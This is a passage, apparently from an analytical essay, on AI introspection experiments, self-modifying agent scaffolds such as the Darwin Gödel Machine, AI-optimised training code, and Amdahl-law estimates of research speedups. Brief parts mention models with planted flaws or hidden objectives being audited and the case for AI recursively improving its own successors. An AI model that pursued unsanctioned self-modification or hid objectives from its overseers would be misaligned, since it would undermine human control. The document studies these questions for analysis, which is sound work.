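Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense. On every trial with an injection, someone has changed the model's activations and the model's state is unusual, while on every other trial neither is true. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model detected the change or the unusual state.

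To separate detecting an injection from noticing any unusual state, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept. This makes the model's state unusual without anyone editing its activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

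The result narrows what a report of an injection means, but the report is still informative. A prompt about an obsession does change the activations, so a model that reports something unusual is right about that much. Similarly, people can tell that they feel dizzy without knowing whether an illness or a drug is the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states and still not know where a disturbance came from.

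Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some total passed a threshold would also do well on Lindsey's test, and nobody would call that self-knowledge. The evidence rules out the crudest version of such a rule. In Zou and colleagues' test, models scored below chance when the injected vectors were random but the same size as the concept vectors, so the size of the disturbance isn't enough to explain detection. Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two concepts in both directions. For nearly a quarter of the pairs made from easily detected concepts, the model detected both injections, which a single threshold along one line can't explain.

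But a more elaborate alarm remains possible, and Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed in November, in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, that it might need little. They disturbed one of nine sentences in the input of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activations.

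| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | Not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even in a network with random weights, the disturbance leaves a trace that a simple classifier can find, so a model may learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The 89.6% result is also fragile, falling to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected the disturbance at a slightly later layer.

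These results seem to conflict with those of Macar and colleagues, who found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, can't tell trials with an injection from trials without one. In their tests, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. But the tasks differ, because a model that must pick one of nine sentences doesn't have to decide whether there was an injection.

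In open models, some apparent detections of injected thoughts probably reflect a tendency to say "yes". *Introspection or entropy?* reports that injections also raised the score for "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Lederman and Mahowald found a subtler form of the problem. At one setting, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers they relied on, Qwen detected real injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so they still think part of the effect is genuine.

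The evidence is consistent with a mechanism that detects many kinds of disturbance to a model's internal state but carries little information about them. It meets Lindsey's first three criteria on a minority of trials, and nobody has shown that it meets the fourth.

It is hard to say how much better the leading models of late 2026 would do, because Lindsey's experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the follow-ups all used open models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, also did best, but among the others, more capable models did not reliably do better. Singh and colleagues point out that, by the same test, Llama 3.1 70B would be substantially better at introspection than Claude. Since a small trained addition made such a difference to Gemma, how developers train a model may matter more than its capability.

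### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

Another way to test self-knowledge is to compare a model with an outside observer. A model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that an observer couldn't learn from its behaviour. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a different model to predict the first from records of that behaviour. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model did.

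This is good evidence that the model used something the records didn't contain, but it may not have inspected anything. A model asked how it would answer a question can silently work out the answer and then describe it. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility and say that Binder and colleagues acknowledged it too. People do the same when they predict what they would order by imagining the menu.

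Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how often software picks a less probable token. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that models generally reported a high temperature just after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

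However, the network never computes the temperature. Software applies it to the scores after the last layer, so the network could only infer it from the text. Failure to report temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether models can access their own activations. Other work by Song and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns knowledge that the network does hold. According to Lederman and Mahowald, that work showed that some smaller models fail to introspect on what they know about language.

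Tests that do concern activations can also be flawed, because a model may pass them without having access to its own activations. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words alone, before any layer had processed them, and these did as well as the models or better. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than if they had always given the most common label.

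Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can deliberately change their activations. They had four models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times and try to raise a score. The score measured a property of the models' activations, such as how positive they were, but the models weren't told this. Because the text was fixed, they could raise the score only by changing their activations. In the main example, the activations became more positive over the session whether the feedback rewarded positivity, rewarded the opposite or was random, and effects elsewhere were small and inconsistent. Lindsey found that models represent "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about aquariums while writing something else, but those models were told what to represent, whereas Aoki and colleagues' models had to work out what the score measured.

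Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems a fair reading, and the strongest support for it comes from models trained to explain themselves.

### Training models to explain their activations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. For a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". Each model receives the feature as a list of numbers in place of a word, and learns from descriptions that researchers' automatic tools have already produced.

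The table compares the explainers on features they had not seen in training and on whole activations. Whole activations are a harder test because the explainers were trained only on single features. Both scales run up to 100, but they measure different things.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
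| Llama 3.1 70B (a larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (unrelated) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The model explains itself better than a larger relative or an unrelated model does, and it needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the copying method. But its predecessor explains it equally well, so the advantage comes from similarity to the model being explained. Format also accounts for part of the other models' disadvantage. The 70-billion-parameter model scored only 12.6 on whole activations until Li and colleagues trained a converter between its activations and those of the smaller model. The model's privileged access to itself is therefore weak, because an observer can obtain it by starting from a related model or building a better converter.

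Here too, a trained copy describes the original, so strictly speaking the model isn't reporting on itself. Activation oracles are similar: they are models, usually built from a copy of another network, that are trained to answer questions about that network's activations. Barez and colleagues report mixed evidence about their value. In one study, AI agents with such tools predicted how a model would behave in changed circumstances no better than agents that just read transcripts. Another study found that models could pass the standard tests for these tools without any access to the activations.

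The descriptions written by Li and colleagues' model can be slightly better than the ones it was trained on. They scored 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the originals, on a measure of how well a description predicts when a feature is active. But the model could not learn to explain anything until human researchers had built the tools that supplied its training data.

### People invent reasons too

Human introspection sets a low standard for models. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and make up plausible ones instead. In one of their experiments, people compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

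Choice blindness experiments are a more vivid example of this. An experimenter shows someone photographs of two faces, asks which is more attractive, and then hands over the rejected photograph as if it were the chosen one. Most people don't notice the switch, and many explain why they chose that face.

Lindsey produced a very similar effect in Claude. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but forced it to answer "bread". When asked about the word afterwards, the model replied that it was an accident. He then injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, as if it had been planning to say the word. This time the model often accepted the answer as its own and made up a reason for it. The model evidently uses its earlier activations to judge what it meant to say, which is a real form of self-knowledge.

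Lederman and Mahowald draw a parallel with Nisbett and Wilson, because in both cases a real signal that something is unusual comes with a made-up account of what it is. The experiments on people and models are too different to show which of them introspects better. They do show that Yudkowsky's hope hasn't come true so far, since nothing in them suggests that a model can watch how it forms a memory or allocates attention in a way that people can't.

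### Too little detail to guide self-improvement

For AI research, the more relevant comparison is between a model's reports and what its developers can measure, and the developers' measurements are more accurate. Rubin and colleagues' probe located the disturbance more accurately than the model did, and it succeeded nearly every time at a stage when the model could only guess. Researchers can also record every activation of a model they control, as often as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

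A model's reports are also very coarse. In OLMo 3 32B, each of the 64 layers outputs 5,120 numbers per token, or about 330,000 in total. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested concept identification, their best result conveyed 1.66 bits of information, enough to pick one of about three equally likely options. They got this result by reading a late layer, not the model's answer.

Some states that influence a model's behaviour hardly appear in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pain state that changed what a model did. Researchers could detect the state where the model formed its answer, and could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than matched controls did, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

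Improving a model takes much more specific knowledge. If a model keeps making carrying mistakes in long sums, a useful report would identify the features that cause them and suggest what to change in the weights or the training. Detecting that something is unusual doesn't provide this information, and a recurring fault may not register as unusual. The closest thing to such a report comes from another part of Li and colleagues' work, in which models learned to predict how replacing one of their activations would change their output. But the correct answers came from replacing the activations and running the network, which researchers can do without asking the model.

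Targeted training may make reports more useful. Barez and colleagues describe models that learned to disclose hidden objectives with high accuracy, and anyone can ask for a self-report in an ordinary chat. They still recommend checking each type of report against outside evidence. If a model's report attributes its answer to a certain feature, for example, researchers should suppress the feature and see whether the answer changes. A report could save a laboratory time by suggesting which of thousands of features to test first, but the test still requires access to the model from outside.

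## Reading and changing its own code and weights

An AI system that could open the files that define it could study them as a programmer would, without needing to sense its own workings. Sotala described how an AGI might get better at recognising patterns and so notice inefficiencies in its own program. Correcting them would free processing time, which it could use to find more. In the simplest case, it would come across a paper with an improved version of an algorithm it already uses and swap the new one in. To show how much better algorithms can help, Sotala cited a production-planning problem on which computers improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000.

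### A sense for code

Yudkowsky blamed the fragility of computer programs partly on the fact that people have no sense for code and must reason about it step by step. By contrast, people still see the same chess pawn when they tilt it, even though every signal from the eye may change. Yudkowsky suggested giving an AI a "codic cortex" that would let it perceive programs the way people see objects.

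His example was the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds a number by calling itself to find the previous two. An iterative program starts at the beginning and keeps adding the last two numbers. The programs look different, but an AI with a good sense for code would see them as the same algorithm, much as people see the same pawn in two positions.

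To improve itself, an AI would have to recognize both that two programs give the same results and that one needs less computation. For example, the simplest recursive program for Fibonacci numbers recalculates the same values so often that it makes more than 200 million calls to find the 40th number. An iterative program needs fewer than 40 additions. Replacing the recursive program with the iterative one would therefore save computation without changing the results.

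Yudkowsky thought that with such a sense, even an AI with fairly primitive general intelligence might program better than people. He did not expect the sense to work on all code, just as human vision works on the orderly scenes people encounter but not on random dots. He suspected that a sense that handled every possible program equally well would be picking up the wrong information.

Language models have acquired something like this sense from training, without anyone designing it. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought existing AI could not work out what two differently built versions of the same data structure have in common. Today's models do this routinely, and it is much of what an agent does when it ports a program. But perception discards detail, and in a program one wrong character can matter. Most of the regressions in the Bun port occurred because the agents were misled by lines that merely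 looked alike, as one would expect from a sense for resemblance. Tests caught many other errors, as they do for human programmers.

### Why trained networks are hard to edit

Sotala describes how a digital mind could improve itself without perfect understanding. It makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself and changes each in a different way. It then tests the copies intensively over a long period, deletes those whose changes were harmful or had no effect, and keeps the rest.

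A self-modifying system could try to prove in advance that a change will help. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites itself only after finding such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, call this kind of proof impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model, and nobody can derive the outcome from the code.

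Sotala expected uploads, which are human minds copied into software, to be harder to modify than an AGI, because people might be able to run uploads before they understood the brain. Trained networks have turned out more like uploads in this respect, since their abilities lie in their weights and not in the short, generic program that runs them. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Reading a 70-billion-parameter model at one weight per second would take a person over 2,200 years and teach them almost nothing about what it can do.

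What an AI can read and usefully change therefore depends on the layer of the system:

| Layer | Who can read it | Who can change it | Time to test a change | What people understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and surrounding software | Developers, and the agent if they allow it | The same | Minutes to hours | The code itself, but not always how the model will respond to it |
| Training code | The developer's staff and the agents they authorise | The same | Seconds for the speed of one operation, up to months for the effect on a finished model | The code itself, but often not why one training method works better |
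| Weights | Anyone with the files | Anyone with the files and enough chips, mainly by further training | Under a minute for a very small update, up to weeks | Very little |
| Activations | Anyone who runs the model on their own machines | The same, for one run at a time | Often under a second | Some features and mechanisms |

Deployed models normally have no access to their own weights, which are stored on the provider's servers. An agent can open only the files its operator makes available, which may include its own instructions and tools but rarely include its weights. Even if a developer gave an agent a copy of its weights, editing the copy would not change the model doing the editing.

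### Agents that rewrite their own software

The top layer is the easiest to edit. A coding agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that supplies its instructions, offers it tools and feeds back the results. Researchers call this program the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies Sotala's procedure to the scaffold and leaves the model's weights alone:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
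2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. It edits a copy of its own scaffold, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Zhang and colleagues started with an agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. After 80 rounds, its success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, an average of one new agent every four hours. The agents gave themselves a better editing tool, which could show selected lines and replace specific text instead of a whole file. They also started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

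Two comparisons suggest why it worked. When the original agent made all the edits itself, rather than leaving them to its improved descendants, the gains soon tapered off, so the descendants were probably better at making improvements. Progress was also worse when the system kept only the latest agent. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, and a system that always built on the current best would have abandoned them.

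But human engineers had already built features like these. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, and it fell short of the best commercial ones. Much of the improvement therefore brought a deliberately bare agent up to known good practice.

### Whether the gains have continued

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify based on how well that agent's descendants have done, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task.

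*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt. This system can also show it another agent's attempt at the same task, or attempts at two different tasks, which helps separate a general weakness from bad luck. Both this system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine started at 50.8% on 60 Polyglot tasks. With the same number of edits and test runs, this system reached 93.2% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%.

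The most careful test produced one of the least favorable results. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) ran each method 12 times and scored the final agents on tasks not used in the search. Their best method gained between four and eight percentage points.

Percentage points can mislead here, because an agent that already solves 80% of its tasks has little room to improve. The last column of this table gives the share of the original failures that each system eliminated:

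| System | Model | Test | Before | After | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 19% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% | 86% |
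| Darzi and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.6% | 24% |
| Darzi and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot | 57.4% | 65.2% | 18% |
| Darzi and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | Polyglot | 22.0% | 28.4% | 8% |

Apart from one outlier, each system eliminated between about a tenth and two fifths of the failures. That share shows no clear trend from 2025 to 2026, but the budgets and starting agents differed too much for a firmer conclusion. It is harder to say whether a single run would keep improving if it went on longer. Zhang and colleagues left that question open, and the later systems also ran on fixed budgets.

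Darzi and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how much of the gain comes from repeated self-improvement. Before the main search, each run tried 96 edits, all one or two steps from the original agent. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, the best of these early edits raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to 85.1%. The full search reached 86.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On Polyglot the gap was larger, with the best early edit scoring 60.6% and the full search 65.2%. So trying many edits and keeping the best one, with hardly any recursion, accounted for about two thirds of the gain on HumanEval+ and two fifths on Polyglot.

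Small tests make it hard to tell whether one agent is better than another. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or about six percentage points. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained five points on SWE-bench, which means it solved three more tasks. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 8,400 tasks. As agents improve, the remaining gains get smaller and need more testing to confirm. Genewein and colleagues name the lack of fast, reliable evaluation as one of the most plausible practical limits on self-improvement.

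Improvements may also help only on the benchmark used to produce them. Liu and colleagues took agents that had improved on Polyglot and tested them on two harder benchmarks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent showed practically no change, going from 16.7% to 13.3% on one and from 41.7% to 43.3% on the other. Their own agent rose to 26.7% and 55.0%. This is encouraging, but they say the cost of the experiments limited how many independent runs they could report.

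### Changing the procedure for improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote the step that turns test logs into instructions for the next edit, and the agent can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step part of the program that the agent can rewrite. The gain on the Polyglot coding benchmark was about the same as with the fixed step.

The change made more difference outside programming, where being good at the task doesn't make an agent better at editing code. The new system reached a median score of 71% at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, compared with zero for the original Darwin Gödel Machine and 59% for a version the researchers had adapted by hand. The difference between 71% and 59% was not statistically significant, so the agent did about as well as the researchers at adapting the procedure. The starting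 score of zero exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format.

Some of what the system learned carried over to a new task. Agents evolved on paper review and robotics could then produce better agents for grading mathematics solutions, while the original agent made little or no progress on that task. The useful additions included a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. *Hyperagents* says its results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. They also concern only fixed sets of tasks and a model whose weights never changed.

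### Faster training code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. According to *Agentic System for Harder Problems*, people define the goals and the evaluations, and the system has sped up the training of Google's Gemini models.

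Google announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel is a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. The two figures are consistent if the kernel had taken about 5% of the training time, since running 5% of a job 23% faster saves about 1% of the whole. Amdahl's law implies that a system would have to improve most of the operations that take up the time to speed up training substantially.

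A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain was most likely larger than Gemini's because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's code heavily. AlphaEvolve also contributed to the design of Google's next AI chips and reduced unnecessary writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%.

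Meta has a similar system. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up production workloads by 1.5 to 2 times and shortened development from weeks to hours. In one case, the system merged a multiplication with the step after it, so that intermediate results could stay in the chip's fast memory. A human expert might well have had the same idea, but finding block sizes that worked for many different inputs would have been slow, because it takes a lot of trial and error.

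Kernels suit this method because a faster kernel is supposed to compute the same thing as the old one, so a computer can check its output and time it almost immediately. Nobody has to understand the weights. Changes to what the network learns can take much longer to test, because their effect may appear only after a long training run. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a system like theirs could rewrite its own training script and train a new model, but left this for future work because of the computing it would require.

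### Training on self-written data

Since nobody knows which numbers to edit by hand, except in narrow cases, the practical way to change a model's weights is to train it further. A model can take part by choosing what to train on. *Hyperagents* lists work by Zweiger and colleagues (2025) among the systems that update weights with data they have generated themselves. That work, called SEAL, uses a small open model:

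1. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications.
2. A copy of the model trains briefly on what it wrote.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system rewards the original model for the kind of writing that led to the best answers.

Copies trained on the passage alone answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. After the model had learned from these rewards, copies trained on its own writing answered 47.0% correctly, slightly more than copies trained on text by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But as the copies learned new passages, they tended to forget earlier ones.

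The model in this experiment learned what to train on without inspecting its weights, much as a student can learn to take better notes without knowing anything about synapses. This skill is useful, but early writers expected a different one from a mind that could read its own program.

*SIA* (2026) compares changing the scaffold with changing the weights when a system writes a kernel that helps predict protein structures. Improving only the scaffold made the kernel 1.14 times as fast. When the system also trained the model on its own attempts, emphasizing the fastest kernels, the kernel became 14.02 times as fast. *SIA* credits the training with teaching the model facts about the chip that no change to the scaffold could have supplied. That may overstate the contrast, because the training stage also generated batches of new kernels, and some of the gain could have come from making more attempts.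 The comparison also covers only one narrow task, and a model that has become very good at writing one kernel hasn't necessarily improved at anything else.

### AI systems that study networks

To edit weights deliberately, someone would first have to work out what they do. AI systems already carry out part of this research. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from the description alone, and software scored the prediction against the real activity. Only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

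Agents can also design their own experiments. In 2025, Anthropic gave an agent a model with a planted flaw and a set of tools, including one for examining the model's features. The agent identified the flaw in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many independent investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Today's models are much more capable, so these rates probably understate what current agents could do. But interpretability tools don't always help such agents, as the mixed results with activation oracles showed.

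Sotala's argument depends on understanding a capable model in enough detail to know which weights to change to make it generally more capable. None of these projects has produced that understanding. The large measured gains come from having the AI write ordinary code or text and testing whether it helps.

### Developers have the same access

An AI's developers can read everything it could read about itself. They have the scaffold, the training code and the weights, and they can record any activation and run AlphaEvolve or an interpretability agent. On this view, the advantage belongs to whoever does the research, and an AI gains nothing from the code being its own.

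The experiments on scaffolds support this objection. If self-modification were special, the changes a model made to its own scaffold should help it more than they help other models. Zhang and colleagues' best agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score rose by 30 percentage points. When they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the same scaffold, its score rose by 40.5 points, from 19.0% to 59.5%. On SWE-bench, Liu and colleagues' scaffold raised the score of the model it had evolved with by 10 points and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 30. The other models started lower and had more room to improve, but there is no sign of a benefit that only the original model could get. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that the "self" in recursive self-improvement describes only the structure of the loop.

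AI can read far more of the evidence than unaided researchers can. At an ordinary reading speed, a person working full time would need about 18 years to read the 690 million tokens that agents wrote during the Bun port. Logs from training runs and recordings of activations are larger still, so in practice people sample them or read only summaries. This is a real advantage, but it comes from speed and scale rather than self-inspection, so it would be just as useful for studying a competitor's model.

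Researchers can run a controlled experiment on an agent by copying it, changing one line in the copy, and giving both the same tasks. They can also undo the change afterwards. Any difference in the results comes from the edit or from the randomness in how models choose tokens, and repeated runs can separate the two. But human researchers can copy a model as easily as an AI can, so this too makes digital minds easier to study without giving AI researchers an advantage over human ones.

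The most important reply is that neuroscientists can't duplicate a person, alter one connection, test both versions and restore the original, the way researchers can with an AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that because AI has rapid, fine-grained access to its own code, design changes could matter much more for AI than genetic changes have for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

The asymmetry in this reply matters for takeoff, even though it doesn't support the idea that an AI has special insight into itself. Human researchers who improve an AI don't become more intelligent by doing so, although they can use the better AI. An AI that does the same research can have its own successor take over the work. In that case, the fact that humans can also open the files isn't much of an objection, because what matters is how much of the research the AI can do. People still choose the goals,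 build the tests and pay for the computing in all of these systems.

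## How much faster thinking speeds up AI research

AI researchers spend a lot of time waiting for computers. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could propose a change to the training method within minutes, but a week-long training run would still take a week. The benefit of faster thinking depends on how much research time goes to waiting, and on whether extra thinking can make some of that waiting unnecessary.

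Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing repeated passages from the training data makes a model better. With made-up but plausible durations, the project might look like this:

| Step | What the researcher does | Days | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Reads earlier results and picks a change to test | 1 | Thinking speed |
| Code | Writes the filter and sets up the training run | 2 | Mostly thinking speed |
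| Experiment | Trains small models with and without the change | 5 | Computing time |
| Analysis | Compares the models and looks for errors | 1 | Mostly thinking speed |
| Decision | Adopts the change, drops it or plans a follow-up | 1 | Thinking speed |

Thinking 30 times as fast would cut the five days of thinking to four hours. The project would still take five days and four hours, so it would run only 1.9 times as fast as before.

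### Amdahl's law

This is Amdahl's law again, with faster thinking in place of extra processors. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting and *s* the factor by which thinking speeds up. If the project used to take one unit of time, the waiting still takes *w*, and the thinking now takes (1 − *w*)/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup of the whole project:

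1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

If thinking becomes 30 times faster and half of research time is spent waiting, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/30), or about 1.9. If a tenth of the time is spent waiting, the factor is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/30), or about 7.7.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 3 times as fast | Thinking 30 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
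| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 25% | 2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 23 | 100 |

When waiting takes up half the time, even a threefold increase in thinking speed achieves half the maximum gain, and very high speeds add little more. Very high speeds make a large difference only where there is hardly any waiting.

Waiting also takes up a larger share of the time as thinking gets faster. If it starts at 10% of the total, it makes up 77% after thinking speeds up 30-fold. A laboratory that seems to have no bottleneck today could therefore run into one soon after its researchers speed up.

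Researchers often think about one experiment while another is running, but the formula assumes that thinking and waiting never overlap. If the five days of thinking in the example overlapped completely with the five days of waiting, the project would already take only five days, and faster thinking would save no time.

It also assumes that the project stays the same. But as Sotala noted, extra processors can also be used for larger problems. In the same way, a laboratory whose researchers think 30 times faster could still spend half its time thinking and do 30 times as much thinking in that half. By this measure it would do 0.5 + 0.5 × 30 = 15.5 times as much work as before. Nearly all the extra work would be thinking, so its value depends on how much the additional thinking improves the research.

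### Fewer, faster researchers

A developer can use its chips to run many copies of a model, or fewer copies at higher speed. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work, need time to coordinate, and sometimes can't start until a colleague has finished. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, 900 researchers at human speed produce only 30 times as much as one.

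A group of 30 researchers who each think 30 times as fast as a person does better. Their number counts as √30, or about 5.5, and their speed counts in full, so their output is 30 × √30, or about 164. The two groups do the same amount of thinking each day, but the small, fast group achieves about 5.5 times as much.

The square root is an assumption. In general, if *N* researchers work at speed *s*, their output is *s* × *N*^*λ*, where *λ* is 1 if research divides perfectly among them and 0 if extra researchers add nothing. The lowest value of *λ* anyone in this debate has suggested is about 0.4.

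| *λ* | 900 researchers at human speed | 30 researchers at 30 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15 | 117 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 164 |
| 0.8 | 231 | 456 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 |

Here, one copy running *s* times as fast is never worse than *s* standard copies, but it usually costs more. If each of its tokens costs *p* times as much, an hour of the fast copy costs the same as an hour of *s* × *p* standard copies. Under the square-root rule, the fast copy is the better purchase only if *s* is greater than *p*. Anthropic's fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't meet this condition. It counts as 2.5, while the 15 standard copies that cost the same count as 3.9, the square root of 15. Moonshot's early offer of four times the speed for twice the price does meet it.

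The comparison also assumes that both groups are equally good at research and that neither has to wait for experiments. When computing power is fixed, waiting for experiments can cancel the advantage of faster thinking.

### When computing power is fixed

Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a month. Each of the 30 fast researchers can run one about every nine days, and thinks as much in that time as a person does in nine months. Each of the 900 human-speed researchers can run one every nine months, so both groups do nine months of human thinking per experiment.

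The fast group leads because it can take more steps that each build on the last. But if every experiment lasts a week, neither group can complete more than about four in sequence in a month, so the lead of 5.5 to 1 mostly disappears for questions that only experiments can settle.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe two obstacles to faster AI research. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI may take months to train, however many researchers are available. They expect both to slow progress, but they think workarounds may exist, because better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. For example, the computing power needed to run leading image-recognition systems at a given level of performance fell by a factor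 of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, an experiment that takes five days now would take 40 hours next year. So far, though, developers haven't used such savings mainly to finish sooner. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has also grown about fourfold a year. A company that wanted faster experiments would have to accept smaller models or find ways to learn about large models from small ones.

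Automated researchers also run on chips, often the same type that experiments need. A laboratory that doubles its AI workforce may therefore have to give up some experiments. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects current trends to lead to AI that designs its own successor if they go far enough, "and given enough compute".

### The slow corporations argument

A thought experiment about "slow corporations" suggests that people underrate the value of faster thinking. It compares three imaginary AI companies that use the same total amount of computing, measured in H100 chips:

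| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | None above the median | Mixed | All world-class |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it switches to AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people and so do 50 years of work in one year.

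Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. The argument's proponents guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its year. If losing time, staff and talent slows progress by a factor of ten, they reason, gaining them should speed it up by at least roughly as much. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why today's companies happen to be at a point where slower thinking would hurt progress a lot but faster thinking would hardly help.

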